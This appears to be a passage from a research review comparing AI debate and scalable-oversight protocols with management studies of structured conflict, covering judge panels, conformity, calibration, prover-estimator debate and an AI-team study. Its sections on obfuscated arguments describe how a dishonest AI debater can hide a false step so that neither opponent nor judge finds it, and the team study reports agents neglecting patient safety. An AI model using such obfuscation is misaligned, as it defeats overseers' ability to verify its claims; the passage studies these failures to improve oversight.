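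*Collaborative Disagreement Resolution for Scalable Oversight* (2026) proposes a protocol based on mediation, in which the advisers themselves, which are capable AI systems, work together to resolve their disagreement. It compares this protocol with debate in front of a weak judge. The hope is that following the truth will be the most efficient way for the systems to agree, so that the process does not depend on a person catching a mistake.

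That hope is plausible when one system has overlooked something that the other can point out. It is less plausible when both share a mistaken belief, because then they have no disagreement to resolve. Agreement can also hide useful information from the supervisor. Suppose two systems answer yes-or-no questions, and each is right 80% of the time, independently of the other. They agree on 68% of the questions, and about 94% of those shared answers are right. If they settle their disagreements correctly three times out of four, 88% of their final answers will be right. A supervisor who sees the original disagreements can send the doubtful 32% of questions to an expert, but the final answers alone don't show which questions those are.

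### Panels of human judges

Carro and colleagues tested several ways of combining judges. In one experiment, 127 people read a debate, answered individually, and then discussed the question in small groups for three to ten minutes. A coordinator encouraged everyone to take part, and the groups did not have to agree. In another, 105 people each discussed the debate with two AI models, one defending each statement.

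The researchers also calculated what would have happened if people had voted. They formed 72 groups of three from people who had read the same debate, and counted the answer each person gave before any discussion as a vote. Weighted voting gave more influence to people who reported more confidence.

| Human judges | Before debate | After debate | After discussion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Majority vote of three | 43.1% | 62.5% | – |
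| Weighted vote of three | 45.8% | 65.3% | – |
| Discussion among people | 52.0% | 63.0% | 62.2% |
| Discussion with two AI models | 50.5% | 54.3% | 57.1% |

The voting rows count group decisions, while the discussion rows count individual answers. Both voting gains were statistically significant (p = .028), but the test compares votes before and after the debate, so it does not show that three voters are better than one judge. Across the three experiments that supplied the voters, about 59% of people were right after the debate. The weighted vote has a margin of error of roughly 11 points either way, so its lead over individual judges could be due to chance. It beat a simple majority by two groups out of 72.

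Voting also makes the effect of debate look larger than it was for the individual voters. If each of three people is right with probability *p*, independently of the others, the majority is right with probability

3*p*² − 2*p*³.

A majority vote of three independent voters is more accurate than a single voter when each voter is right more than half the time, and less accurate when each is right less than half the time. If debate raises each voter's accuracy from 45% to 58%, a gain of 13 points, the majority's accuracy rises from 42.5% to 61.9%, a gain of 19.4 points. The real gains were almost the same, at 13 points for individual voters and 19.4 for majorities. Voting lowered accuracy before the debate and raised it afterwards, so the final accuracy is a better measure of voting's value than the gain.

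Free discussion did not improve accuracy, as six of the 127 people changed from a wrong answer to a right one and seven changed from right to wrong. This fits Schweiger and Sandberg's finding that consensus groups did not significantly outperform their average member, although the tasks were very different.

The discussions with two AI models come closer to structured conflict, because the models took opposite sides and the person joined in. Nine people switched to the right answer and six to the wrong one, a difference too small to be significant. These people had already read a debate on the same question, so the discussion may have added little new.

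### Panels of AI judges

For the AI panels, Carro and colleagues again assigned true beliefs to some judges and false ones to others. The majority always had one more judge than the minority, and it held the true belief in half of the panels. Uniform panels consisted of copies of Claude Sonnet 4. Diverse panels mixed five models and also gave the judges different personal backgrounds.

| AI judges | Before debate | After debate | After discussion |
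|---|---|---|---|
| Three copies, majority vote | 50.5% | 53.8% | – |
| Three copies, weighted vote | 52.5% | 55.3% | – |
| Three copies, free discussion | 51.1% | 50.5% | 50.0% |
| Three copies, required to agree | 50.8% | 49.0% | 44.0% |
| Seven copies, free discussion | 50.5% | 50.9% | 48.1% |
| Three diverse judges, free discussion | 59.9% | 59.5% | 63.1% |
| Seven diverse judges, free discussion | 61.3% | 58.3% | 64.3% |

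None of these panels became significantly more accurate from reading the debate. This may be due more to the choice of model than to the use of panels, since Claude Sonnet 4 had not benefited from debate as a single judge either, although some other models had. Voting also cannot improve accuracy much when three copies of one model tend to make the same mistakes.

Requiring agreement reduced accuracy from 49.0% to 44.0% (p = .022). Part of the drop may come from the scoring, because the researchers counted a panel as wrong if it failed to agree, which happened in 4.1% of cases. A supervisor who needs a verdict would also count those cases as failures, but they are less dangerous than confident agreement on a wrong answer.

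The discussions also showed strong pressure to conform. In uniform three-judge panels that did not have to reach consensus, judges in the minority changed their answers 25.1% of the time, compared with 8.2% for judges in the majority. When the panel had to reach consensus, the minority's rate rose to 53.8%.

Conformity can leave average accuracy unchanged in this design. If a quarter of minority judges switch to the majority's answer, whether they are right or wrong, accuracy rises from 67% to 75% in panels with a correct majority and falls from 33% to 25% in panels with a mistaken majority, so the average stays at 50%. The average changes only if correct and mistaken minority judges switch at different rates.

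In the uniform panels, correct minorities gave way more often than mistaken ones. With three judges, correct minorities abandoned the right answer 25.8% of the time, while mistaken minorities adopted it 17.7% of the time. With seven judges, the rates were 16.5% and 8.6%. In diverse panels, mistaken minorities gave way more often. With seven judges, 27.8% of mistaken minority judges gave way, compared with 11.1% of correct ones.

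The evidence for conformity is much stronger than the evidence that wrong answers are more persuasive. The gap between correct and mistaken minorities in three-judge uniform panels was not statistically significant. Diversity made a significant difference with seven judges, and discussion raised the accuracy of those diverse panels by six points (p = .006). The researchers varied the models and personal backgrounds together, so the result does not show which helped. They also did not test voting in diverse panels, so a vote might have done as well as discussion.

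### AI teams that review their own work

*Aligning AI Teams* (Srinivasan, Matthews and colleagues, 2026) studied AI systems that work together. In one task, a manager and eight programmers, all running on the same model, built a program to decide which hospital patients to treat for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. The team's instructions were to catch at least 95% of cases and keep the average cost per patient at or below $1,000.

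No program could meet both goals. Treatment cost $4,000 and discharge cost $500, so the budget covered treatment for only 14 of the 100 test patients, but 28 had sepsis. The experiment therefore measured how a team traded safety against cost, using a single agent's choice as the standard. Teams running on Mythos Preview, the most capable model tested, had a catch rate 59 percentage points lower than a single agent's. The gap was about 35 points for two other models and 5 points or less for the remaining two.

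The researchers then tried to close the gap. They gave the team a group chat, or required a reviewer to approve each piece of work. The reviewers were either separate agents, the other programmers, or the manager, and some were told to check the safety of the whole system. None of this worked reliably across models, though the group chat helped somewhat with two models. The best results came from making one agent responsible for the safety of the whole system and having the manager write down the safety requirements.

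Srinivasan and colleagues attribute much of the gap to diffusion of responsibility, in which each member of a group leaves a problem for someone else. Agents in teams were less likely to test the finished program, notice that it would harm patients and try to fix it. Single agents scored 24 points higher than teams on safety, averaged over the models, but the difference fell to 4 points and was no longer significant after the researchers accounted for those three behaviours. The AI model that labelled the behaviours had access to each program's final results, which may have influenced its labels. The explanation also fitted less well in a second task, where the teams built a news recommender.

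Most of these reviewers were approving one component at a time, whereas a devil's advocate attacks the whole plan, so the results are weak evidence against criticism in general. They do suggest that an organisation should not rely on AI agents to check one another's work unless one of them is responsible for the overall result.

### When the judge takes no part

A judge who reads an AI debate alone has no group to agree with, so the management experiments' comparison between conflict and consensus does not apply directly. The advantage of conflict could still carry over if it comes from better arguments, which a reader can use as well as a participant, but not if it comes from what people do while arguing, such as contributing their own knowledge or repairing a plan under attack.

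Schweiger and Sandberg's results suggest that taking part in the debate matters. Their conflict groups produced recommendations better than any member's own, which a judge choosing between two fixed answers cannot do. Studies of dialectical inquiry suggest the same. Counterplans often failed to help people who read them alone, but managers who argued over them did as well as managers who used devil's advocacy. This contrast between reading and arguing is weaker evidence, because the experiments on reading mostly used the expert approach as their baseline, while those on arguing used consensus. Valacich and Schwenk also found dialectical inquiry weaker than devil's advocacy even in groups that argued.

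The advantage over consensus is therefore a poor basis for predicting how accurate a lone judge will be, but it is more relevant to how several judges should work together. The management results predict that a panel would do better if some members had to argue against the emerging verdict than if everyone talked freely. Researchers could test this by giving the same debates to panels that vote without discussion, panels that discuss freely, and panels that split into two sides before voting. Without the panels that skip discussion, researchers couldn't tell whether structured discussion improved the verdicts or free discussion made them worse.

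Until someone runs that test, an organisation with three people to judge an AI debate has good reason to collect their answers separately before they talk. Doing so takes little effort, preserves any disagreement, and protects a correct minority from pressure to conform. If the three then discuss the question, the organisation can compare their answers from before and after to see whether the discussion helped.

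## Bringing hidden assumptions to light

Collecting judges' answers before they talk protects a panel from conformity, but it cannot help when every judge shares a false belief that nobody mentions. Mason designed dialectical inquiry to uncover such beliefs. In the management experiments, people who used structured conflict reported rethinking their assumptions more than people who sought consensus. AI debate can also expose a hidden assumption, but usually only if a debater gains by attacking it.

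### Assumptions, errors and missing evidence

An assumption is an unstated premise that a plan depends on. *Assumptional Analysis*, a guide from Kilmann Diagnostics, the company of Ralph Kilmann, who helped develop the method, describes how to find such premises. A group lists everyone with a stake in its conclusion and asks, for each one, what would have to be true for the conclusion to hold. The members write each answer in the form that best supports the conclusion, however ridiculous it sounds, and check later whether it is true.

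The hospital with the new scheduling rules shows how an assumption differs from a factual error and from missing evidence. If the proposal puts last year's cancellations at 500 and the records show 600, that is a factual error, which anyone with the records can correct. If the hospital never recorded how long operations took, evidence is missing, and the manager knows what to ask for. But suppose the rules give earlier theatre slots to operations that surgeons estimate will be short. The rules will work only if surgeons keep estimating honestly despite this incentive. The proposal does not mention this, so nobody thinks to check it. The assumption may well be true, but it is dangerous for the hospital to depend on it without knowing.

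### Mason's field study

The company in *A Dialectical Approach to Strategic Planning* was RMK Abrasives. According to Simko, its top executives had split into two camps with almost completely opposite views of how the organisation worked. A deadline was close, and they had no time to test the assumptions behind either view.

Mason presented both sides to the executives himself, focusing on what each side assumed. He showed that every ordinary operating figure he used, such as profit or return on investment, could support either the plan or the counterplan. The executives disagreed about the assumptions they used to interpret the figures, though they had believed they disagreed about the figures themselves.

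An invented company shows how the same figures can support opposite plans. Its sales have fallen, and it can either cut prices or improve the product. The chance that each plan succeeds depends on what customers care about:

| Plan | If customers care most about price | If customers care most about quality |
|---|---|---|
| Cut prices | 80% | 30% |
| Improve the product | 40% | 70% |

If an executive thinks there is a probability *a* that customers care most about price, they should give the price cut a 0.3 + 0.5*a* chance of success and the better product a 0.7 − 0.3*a* chance. These chances are equal when *a* is 0.5. An executive who puts *a* at 0.7 will favour the price cut (65% against 49%), while a colleague who puts it at 0.3 will favour the better product (61% against 45%). Both can cite the fall in sales as proof that the company must act. Another year of sales figures will not settle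 their dispute unless the figures show why customers left.

Mason allowed no new evidence into the debate itself, but later versions of the method are less strict. In the University of Udine's *Dialectical Approach*, a set of teaching notes, the group writing the counterplan uses each opposing assumption to look for new data as well as to reinterpret the old. Looking for new data seems better when there is time, since the executives of the invented company could settle their disagreement by surveying lost customers.

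The study shows that an outsider can make executives' assumptions visible. Like the later field studies, it had no control group, so it does not show that the debate was necessary. RMK's executives had also split into two camps before Mason arrived, so each camp's assumptions already had opponents. An assumption that both camps shared would have been harder to find.

### Surfacing assumptions step by step

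In the late 1970s, Ian Mitroff, James Emshoff and others turned Mason's approach into a procedure that a planning group could follow. Mitroff, Emshoff and Kilmann (1979), in *Assumptional Analysis*, describe it as a systematic way to uncover assumptions, analyse their effects and challenge them. Simko sets out the four steps of a version that Emshoff and Mitroff published in 1978:

1. **Specify.** The group examines its existing strategies and the data behind them, and writes down what each strategy assumes.
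2. **Negate.** Members replace each assumption with its opposite and reread the data to see whether a different strategy would now make sense.
3. **Integrate.** They pool the assumptions from both sides and produce a list that they can accept.
4. **Rebuild.** They work out the best strategy that the accepted assumptions support.

A long list of assumptions is hard to debate, so participants also rated how important each one was and how certain they were of it. Simko thinks these ratings did much to focus the debate. The invented company shows why both matter. Suppose its executives agree that *a* is 0.6. They would cut prices, with a 60% chance of success. If they could first find out what customers care about, they would choose the right plan in either case, and their chance of success would be

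0.6 × 0.8 + 0.4 × 0.7 = 0.76.

Checking the assumption therefore raises their chance of success by 16 percentage points. If they were already 95% sure that customers care most about price, checking would raise it only from 77.5% to 79.5%. Checking an assumption that changed both plans' chances by the same amount would not help, however uncertain the assumption was, because the answer would not affect which plan they chose.

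Mason and Mitroff used a similar procedure at a company they gave the pseudonym Majestic Metals. The managers debated assumptions first within each group and then between groups. Debating within a group first gives members a chance to notice a belief they all share before they have to defend a position against outsiders. Mason and Mitroff concluded that the procedure had helped the managers base their decision on the broadest possible knowledge.

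### Which form of conflict produces better assumptions

Simko reports that in a 1986 group experiment by Schweiger, Sandberg and Ragan, dialectical inquiry and devil's advocacy both led to better assumptions than consensus did, and dialectical inquiry was more effective than devil's advocacy at bringing assumptions to the surface. The second result is plausible because people have to list a plan's assumptions before they can write a counterplan that negates them, whereas a devil's advocate can criticize the plan's arithmetic without listing its assumptions.

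Later experiments did not confirm the advantage of dialectical inquiry. In their 1989 study of managers, Schweiger and colleagues found no differences between dialectical inquiry and devil's advocacy. Members of groups using either method reported re-evaluating their own assumptions more than members of consensus groups did. In the 1994 experiment by Stone and colleagues, the devil's advocacy groups produced the better assumptions, though they took longer to write their plans.

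The advantage of conflict over consensus is more consistent. Simko reports that Schweiger and Sandberg found, for assumptions as well as recommendations, that conflict groups improved on even their best member, while consensus groups showed no significant improvement.

Outside raters can judge whether a listed assumption is clear and relevant, but they may not notice that the most dangerous one is missing. People who say they re-evaluated their assumptions may have kept all of them. These measures are indirect, but they support a modest prediction about AI debate. A judge should be better at naming the assumptions behind an answer after reading either a two-sided debate or a proposer-critic debate than after consultancy, and neither form of debate should reliably beat the other. The prediction is weaker for a judge who only reads, because the group members in the experiments did the arguing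 themselves.

### Discovering options and choosing between them

Mitroff saw dialectical inquiry as a way to discover new alternatives, while the judge in most AI debate experiments picks one of two given answers. An AI debater wins by convincing the judge, but in a passage that Simko quotes from *On Strategic Assumption-Making*, Mitroff and Emshoff (1979) wrote that neither side in a dialectical debate should try to convince the other. Each should show why it sees the situation as it does, so that both discover that one side takes for granted what the other does not.

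*Strategic Assumptions Surfacing and Testing*, a summary from the University of Cambridge's Institute for Manufacturing, lists four principles behind the method. The method is adversarial, because opposing an assumption is the best way to test it. It is participative, because the knowledge needed to solve a complex problem is spread among many people. It is integrative, because the group must end with one set of assumptions and one plan. It also aims to deepen managers' understanding. AI debate is fully adversarial but not integrative.

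As a result, a judge can reach the correct verdict while a false assumption goes unexamined. Suppose the two AI systems at the hospital debate whether the new scheduling rules will lead to fewer cancelled operations than the present ones. One argues that the new rules use theatre time better. The other replies that surgeons underestimate how long operations take. Both assume that theatre time is the main problem. In fact, most cancellations happen because no recovery bed is free:

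| Schedule | Cancelled because an earlier operation overran | Cancelled for lack of a bed | Total per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Present rules | 200 | 400 | 600 |
| New rules | 140 | 400 | 540 |
| New rules, with operations spread out to suit the supply of beds | 140 | 150 | 290 |

The manager correctly chooses the new rules, so an experiment would count the debate as a success. But the hospital still cancels 250 more operations than it needs to. Neither debater had a reason to mention the bed shortage, because it adds 400 cancellations to both sides and so cannot change who wins. *Dialectical Decision Theory* calls this mistake an error of the third kind, which means solving the wrong problem. The first two kinds come from statistics and are seeing an effect that is not there and missing one that is.

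How the question is asked matters. If the manager had asked whether the new rules were a good way to reduce cancellations, a critic could have won by pointing out the bed shortage. Irving and colleagues' 2018 proposal also lets each agent state its own answer, so an agent that noticed the shortage could have proposed the third schedule and beaten an opponent that had not. Debate therefore differs most from dialectical inquiry in experiments that fix both answers in advance. Even with an open question, two copies of the same model may overlook the same thing.

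### Narrowing a dispute to one claim

AI debate works best at exposing an assumption that only one side needs. Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues (2025), in *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate*, give an example in which one AI system has written a large change to a program and another reviews it:

- The reviewer claims that one function returns the wrong value for a certain input.
- The programmer goes through the function step by step and argues that the value is right.
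- The reviewer picks out a single step, which uses code from a shared library, and claims that the library does not behave as the programmer thinks.
- The programmer cites the library's documentation.
- The reviewer replies that the company's live system runs a different version from the one in the documentation.

A human judge can quickly look up the version number without reading the program. The debate has also exposed the programmer's hidden assumption that the documentation matched the live system. The reviewer looked for this weakness because finding it would win the debate.

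AI debate is efficient because it leaves almost all of an argument unexamined. If every claim depends on four smaller ones and the argument is five levels deep, it rests on 4⁵ = 1,024 basic claims, and the debate examines one of them. In assumption surfacing, by contrast, a group lists all the assumptions before deciding which to debate. Examining a single claim is enough for the judge only if the opponent can find a false claim whenever the argument contains one.

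### Arguments whose flaw nobody can find

An obfuscated argument violates that condition because neither debater can find the false step in it. Unlike a hidden assumption, the false step appears openly in the argument, among many true steps that look just like it.

Brown-Cohen and colleagues illustrate the problem with a very large number that is the product of two large primes. The Miller–Rabin test quickly shows that the number is not prime, but it does not reveal the factors, and nobody knows an efficient way for ordinary computers to find them. A dishonest debater claims that the number is prime. It divides the smaller numbers that could be factors into ten ranges and claims that no range contains a factor. The opponent knows that at least one of these claims is false but has to guess which. The dishonest debater then divides the range the opponent picks into ten again, and the process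 repeats. By the end, the opponent has almost certainly ended up in a range that contains no factor, so the judge finds nothing wrong.

Such arguments emerged without prompting in debate experiments that Barnes reported in 2020. One remedy, from the earlier work on doubly-efficient debate, is to make the debater write out the whole argument in steps that a person can judge. For the program, this would mean documenting how and why every piece of code works, so the debate would lose the efficiency of following a single dispute.

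### Prover-estimator debate

Brown-Cohen and colleagues proposed a different remedy, which removes the need for the opponent to find the flaw. One debater, the prover, breaks its claim into subclaims. The other, the estimator, only states how likely the subclaims are to be true. The prover then picks a subclaim and says whether the estimator's probability is too high, too low or about right. The prover breaks that subclaim down in turn, and the process repeats until a person can judge what is left. At that last stage the prover's reward is

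*s* × (*h* − *p*),

where *p* is the estimator's probability and *h* is 1 if the person finds the claim true and 0 if not. The prover sets *s* to +1 by saying that *p* is too low, to −1 by saying that it is too high, and to 0 by accepting it. The estimator loses whatever the prover gains. Earlier rounds have similar rewards, which depend on whether the estimator's new probabilities are consistent with its previous ones.

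Suppose a dishonest prover offers ten subclaims, exactly one of which is false, and neither side can tell which. The estimator can assign a 0% chance to the whole argument being right and a 90% chance to each subclaim being true. These probabilities are consistent because the estimator assigns probabilities to combinations of subclaims, so it can rule out the one in which all ten are true. If the prover claims that 90% is too low for some subclaim, it gains 0.1 nine times out of ten and loses 0.9 the other time, for an average gain of 0.9 × 0.1 − 0.1 × 0.9 = 0. Claiming that 90% is too high also gains nothing on average. Under the older rules, an opponent guessing at random would have missed the flaw nine times out of ten.

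An honest prover faces a difficulty of its own. If all ten subclaims are true and the estimator still gives each a 90% chance, the prover can say that 90% is too low and gain 0.1 every time. But with 100 subclaims, the estimator can reject the argument while giving each one a 99% chance, and the prover's gain shrinks to 0.01. The protocol therefore works well only for arguments that small doubts cannot overturn. Brown-Cohen and colleagues call this property stability. If no subclaim's answer has more than a probability *ε* of being wrong, an argument is *ρ*-stable when

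probability that the conclusion changes ≤ *ρ* × *ε*,

whatever the value of *ε* and however the errors are related. An argument that needs all of its 100 subclaims has a *ρ* of 100, because a 1% doubt about each is enough to make it certain that one of them fails. Now suppose the claim is that most studies find a drug effective, and two thirds of them do. To remove the majority, a quarter of the favourable studies would have to be wrong, so *ρ* is 4 however many studies there are.

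The honest prover's guaranteed average reward is 1/*ρ*^(*d*+1), where *d* is the number of levels. With three levels, the reward is 1/256 when *ρ* is 4 and 1/10,000 when *ρ* is 10. The estimator's errors have to be small compared with this reward, so a smaller reward requires more computation. At three levels, doubling *ρ* multiplies the proof's upper limit on that computation by 256. Each extra subclaim per level multiplies that limit by at least eight, so the prover can offer only a few subclaims at a time.

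Brown-Cohen and colleagues proved that an honest prover wins if it has a stable argument and can answer all of its own subclaims. They also proved that an estimator can compete with a dishonest prover on average if it uses somewhat more computation, even when the argument is unstable and obfuscated. The protocol rejects a true conclusion that has only unstable arguments, which is a safer mistake than accepting a false one. The July 2026 revision corrects the earlier main theorem, which relied on a faulty definition of stability. These are mathematical results about idealised debaters, and the paper does not test the protocol on AI models.

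The protocol partly resembles the planning groups' ratings of importance and certainty, because the estimator's probabilities express certainty and *ρ* limits how much the conclusion can depend on any small doubt. But the estimator can only express doubt about subclaims that the prover has listed. The proof assumes a correct procedure for working out a claim from its subclaims. If that procedure leaves out a premise, as a scheduling argument might leave out recovery beds, the estimator never assigns that premise a probability. Prover-estimator debate therefore addresses flaws that nobody can find among the stated subclaims, but finding unstated assumptions requires another method.

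### Whether a correction carries over to related claims

If a debate corrects a judge's assumption, the judge should also do better on other questions that depend on it. Carro and colleagues tested this in a variation of their main experiment. As before, people chose between two statements and then read the debate about them, but this time they went on to answer a question about a different statement on the same general topic.

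On supersonic aircraft, for example, the debate was about American policy in the 1970s, and the later question was about an accident in 2000. The true statement was that the accident involved a commercial flight and disrupted the market, and the false one was that it involved a test flight and showed that such aircraft were not feasible. Someone who believes that supersonic airliners never existed will tend to get both questions wrong. The researchers told the debaters to argue in line with a general view of the topic, so the debate gave judges a chance to revise that belief as well as their answer.

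Before the debate, 45 of 89 people (50.6%) answered correctly. Afterwards, 52 (58.4%) answered the related question correctly, but this does not establish a benefit (p = 1.0). The p-value is that high because the researchers adjusted it for the number of tests they ran. Without the adjustment, the p-value for 52 correct answers against guessing would be about 0.14, still not significant. The 95% confidence interval for the later accuracy runs from 49% to 67%, so the debate may have had no effect or helped considerably. Reliably distinguishing a true accuracy of 58.4% from guessing would take about 270 people.

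Carro and colleagues nevertheless conclude that the benefit carries over, partly because accuracy on the related question was almost the same as accuracy on the debated question in the main experiment. But the confidence interval for that difference runs from 15 points in one direction to 13 in the other, which is too wide to show that the two are equivalent. The same test also found no improvement when the judge was Claude Sonnet 4, to which the researchers had assigned true or false beliefs (51.8% before and 51.0% after).

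Even a clear gain could have more than one explanation. A judge might answer the question about the accident correctly because a debater mentioned it, without giving up any general belief. The first and last questions also differed, so some of the change could come from one being easier than the other.

### Measuring assumptions in AI debate

A more direct test could use problems that contain a false assumption known to the experimenters. In some problems, exposing the assumption would help one debater win. In others, both debaters' answers would depend on it equally, as the two scheduling proposals depended on the supply of beds. The experimenters would give each problem to judges under consultancy, two-sided debate and proposer-critic debate, and to a group of judges who receive no advice.

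Afterwards, each judge would answer Kilmann Diagnostics' question of what would have to be true for the conclusion to hold. Specialists would have listed the important assumptions in advance. If they had listed five, and a judge named eight assumptions that included four of those five, the judge would have found 80% of the important ones, and half of the judge's suggestions would have been useful. Both figures are necessary because a debate that made judges suspicious of everything would score well on the first figure but poorly on the second. The judges could also rate each assumption's importance and certainty, to show whether they knew which one to check first.

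Asking judges a second question that depends on the same assumption but shares no facts with the debate would test whether the correction carries over. Half of the judges should read a debate on an unrelated topic before answering it, to control for the question's difficulty. Detecting a difference of about eight points between the two halves would take about 540 people in each, at the usual 5% significance level and with an 80% chance of detecting it.

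Finally, the judges could propose their own answer, and specialists could count how often it was better than both debated answers. This would measure the discovery that Mitroff had in mind, which judge accuracy does not measure. If incentives matter as much as the hospital example suggests, debate should expose a false assumption much more often when one debater gains from exposing it than when both depend on it. Letting the debaters choose their own answers should then reduce the difference between these two cases.

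## Satisfaction, acceptance and confidence

Management researchers also asked people what they thought of each procedure and the resulting decision. Members of groups that argued usually accepted their decisions less readily than members of consensus groups. However, people who only read conflicting advice were more satisfied than people who read a single expert's report. Neither reaction shows whether a decision was right. In one AI experiment, people gained more confidence from a single adviser than from a debate, although only the debate made them more accurate.

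Four reactions to a group decision are easy to confuse. Suppose the hospital's five managers reject the new scheduling rules. One manager may think the meeting was well run (satisfaction with the process) and agree to carry out the decision (acceptance), yet be unwilling to work with the same people again. That manager may also think there is only a 40% chance that the group was right (confidence). Of the four reactions, researchers can check only confidence against the correct answer.

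### Groups that argue

Chanin and Simko report that in the 1986 case experiment by Schweiger, Sandberg and Ragan, the groups that used structured conflict were less satisfied with the process than the consensus groups. In their 1989 study of middle managers, Schweiger and colleagues found that members of the conflict groups accepted their decisions less readily, even though outside raters thought those decisions were better. The managers' reactions improved as they gained experience with the methods.

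People may be less willing to accept a plan because hearing every objection made them doubt it, perhaps with good reason, or because they resent having lost the argument. Their willingness to work together again helps to separate these causes, because doubts about a plan are no reason to avoid one's colleagues. *Virtual Group Strategic Decision Making Using Structured Conflict and Consensus Approaches* (Fjermestad, 2005) compared online groups that used dialectical inquiry with groups that used a consensus method. The consensus groups reported more acceptance and more willingness to work together again. Conflict therefore seems to do some social harm, even when people argue through a computer.

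The business-game experiment of Chanin and Simko is an exception. They used the same questionnaire as the 1986 study and expected the conflict groups to be less satisfied, but found the opposite. Their paper is inconsistent about devil's advocacy. The abstract reports higher satisfaction with dialectical inquiry than with either of the other methods, while the findings report higher satisfaction with both dialectical inquiry and devil's advocacy than with consensus. In both passages, dialectical inquiry was preferred to consensus, and the researchers write that participants found it exhilarating, especially the debate.

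One possible reason is that teams in a business game compete with other companies, so a colleague who attacks a plan is still on the same side. Another possible reason is chance, because each method had only 16 students in four groups and eight managers in two groups. Members of a group share the same good or bad meeting, so their ratings are not independent. If the correlation between two members' ratings is 0.3, 16 people in groups of four provide about as much information as eight independent people (16/(1 + 3 × 0.3) ≈ 8.4).

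### People who read the arguments

Readers reacted differently from most groups. In Schwenk's 1984 experiment, *Effects of Planning Aids and Presentation Media on Performance and Affective Responses*, people who received a critique or a counterplan were more satisfied with the process than those who received only an expert's report.

The social strain of conflict probably falls on the people who argue. A planner may have to defend months of work against a colleague, lose, and then help carry out the colleague's plan. A reader of two reports has nothing to defend and may never meet the authors. The same is true of the hospital's operations manager, who reads what two AI systems wrote about the scheduling rules. Evidence from management research that conflict lowers acceptance is therefore a weak reason to expect a lone judge to dislike AI debate.

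However, the group studies compared conflict with consensus, while Schwenk compared it with a single expert. If people like free discussion best, conflict next and a lone expert least, both results would appear even if arguing had no social downside. Readers may also have been more satisfied because they received two documents instead of one. A fairer test would compare arguing over a plan with discussing it freely, both among people who took part and among people who only read the transcripts. If the social explanation is right, conflict should lower satisfaction among the participants but not among the readers.

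### A panel that must agree

A panel of human judges that has to reach one verdict is a harder case, because it could bring back the social cost that a lone judge avoids. After the AI systems argue, the judges have to settle their own differences, and one of them may have to sign a verdict that they think is wrong. This could be less unpleasant than a planning dispute, since a judge can attack an AI critic's point without attacking a colleague's work. But a judge who gives way under pressure from colleagues has much the same reason to resent the result as a planner who lost a debate.

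Acceptance matters more when people have to carry out the decision. If the panel approves new scheduling rules, surgeons and ward staff have to work with them, and a manager who privately rejects the decision may do little to make it succeed. Nobody has to support a verdict that is used only to reward or penalise an AI system in training.

No known experiment has measured satisfaction or acceptance in such a panel. Carro and colleagues let their human panels disagree, but they recorded how discussion affected confidence. Among the 50 participants who started with a false general belief about the topic, accuracy rose from 30% to 48% after they read the debate and stayed there after the discussion. Their average confidence, on a scale from 0 to 100, rose from 57 to 63 after the debate and to 68 after the discussion. The discussion seems to have made these people more confident but no more accurate,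 although the published significance test covers the whole rise from 57 to 68, not the discussion alone.

Agreement among judges can hide doubt, just as agreement between AI advisers can. If three managers approve the rules but privately put the chance that the rules are safe at 90%, 85% and 30%, anyone who sees only the verdict will miss the third manager's doubt. Confidence does not reliably keep a dissenter from giving way. In the AI panels of Carro and colleagues, minority judges who gave way had been only slightly less confident beforehand than those who held out (77.8 against 80.8). An organisation that needs a single verdict should therefore ask each judge afterwards, in private, how likely the verdict is to be correct.

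### Feeling helped without being more accurate

The most troubling management result comes from *An Evaluation of the Effectiveness of Dialectical Inquiry Systems*, where MBA students found conflicting predictions more helpful but did not predict significantly better. This happened in only one of the paper's comparisons, so it does not show that conflict always feels helpful. Still, a researcher who had only asked the students for their opinions would have drawn the wrong conclusion.

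Comparing two forecasts takes effort, which people can easily mistake for progress. The dialectical inquiry groups in Fjermestad's online experiment may have made the same mistake, since they felt they had evaluated the problem more deeply, but their decisions were no better. The students may also have learned something from the conflict but failed to apply it consistently, in which case their opinion of the advice was partly right.

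Distrust is no better a guide to how well people judge arguments. After their first reading-comprehension experiment, Parrish and colleagues surveyed 91 of the people who had judged the arguments. A quarter said they mistrusted the arguments, but mistrust was unrelated to performance. People who reported reading the extracts from the story, however, were significantly more accurate than the others.

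### How calibration works

A judge is well calibrated if their stated confidence matches how often they are right. Of all the verdicts that a calibrated judge gives with 80% confidence, about 80% are correct. Researchers often summarise confidence and correctness together in the Brier score:

Brier score = average of (*p* − *o*)²,

where *p* is the judge's stated probability that a verdict is right, and *o* is 1 if it is right and 0 if it is wrong. Lower scores are better. Three invented judges each give 100 verdicts, of which 70 are correct:

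| Judge | Stated confidence | Brier score |
|---|---|---|
| Anna | 70% every time | 0.21 |
| Ben | 90% on 50 verdicts (45 correct) and 50% on the other 50 (25 correct) | 0.17 |
| Carla | 95% every time | 0.27 |

Carla's misplaced certainty gives her a worse score than the 0.25 a judge would get by always saying 50%. Anna and Ben are both perfectly calibrated, but Ben's confidence is more useful because it shows which verdicts to check. If a specialist who never errs reviews Ben's 50 doubtful verdicts, 95 of the 100 final verdicts will be correct. Anna's confidence doesn't show which verdicts to check, so the specialist would have to review 50 at random, and about 85 of the 100 final verdicts would be correct.

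### How confident judges are after AI debates

In the 2024 experiment by Khan and colleagues, human judges had lower Brier scores with debate than with consultancy. After debates, the judges were right more often than they expected. They were at least 75% confident on 65% of the questions, and they were right on 94% of those. Their accuracy on all the questions was 88%, so they must have been right on about 77% of the rest.

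Other judges were overconfident. Michael and colleagues found that judges of debates between people were right in 88% of the cases where they reported at least 95% confidence, so they made more than twice as many mistakes as their confidence implied. Rahman and colleagues found overconfidence under both debate and consultancy, mostly when judges reported more than 80% confidence. The Brier score, where lower is better, was 0.231 for debate and 0.335 for consultancy. A judge who always reported 50% would score 0.25, so debate was only slightly better than that and consultancy was much worse.

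Rahman and colleagues also found that, among judges with mainstream views who were wrong before and after the session, confidence rose by 20.0 points after consultancy and by 9.9 points after debate. Judges who began with a correct answer and a confidence of 40 or less were less likely to abandon that answer after debate (11.8%) than after consultancy (40.7%).

Carro and colleagues found an even clearer split between confidence and accuracy:

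| What people did | Accuracy, before and after | Average confidence, before and after |
|---|---|---|
| Questioned a consultant | 51.3% to 48.8% | 57.4 to 73.4 |
| Read a debate | 41.3% to 57.6% | 58.2 to 67.9 |

The consultant raised confidence by 16 points without improving accuracy, while the debate raised it by about 10 points and improved accuracy. Both increases in confidence were statistically significant. Participation may explain some of the difference, since people questioned the consultant but only read the debate. It cannot explain all of it, because Rahman's judges could ask questions under both protocols.

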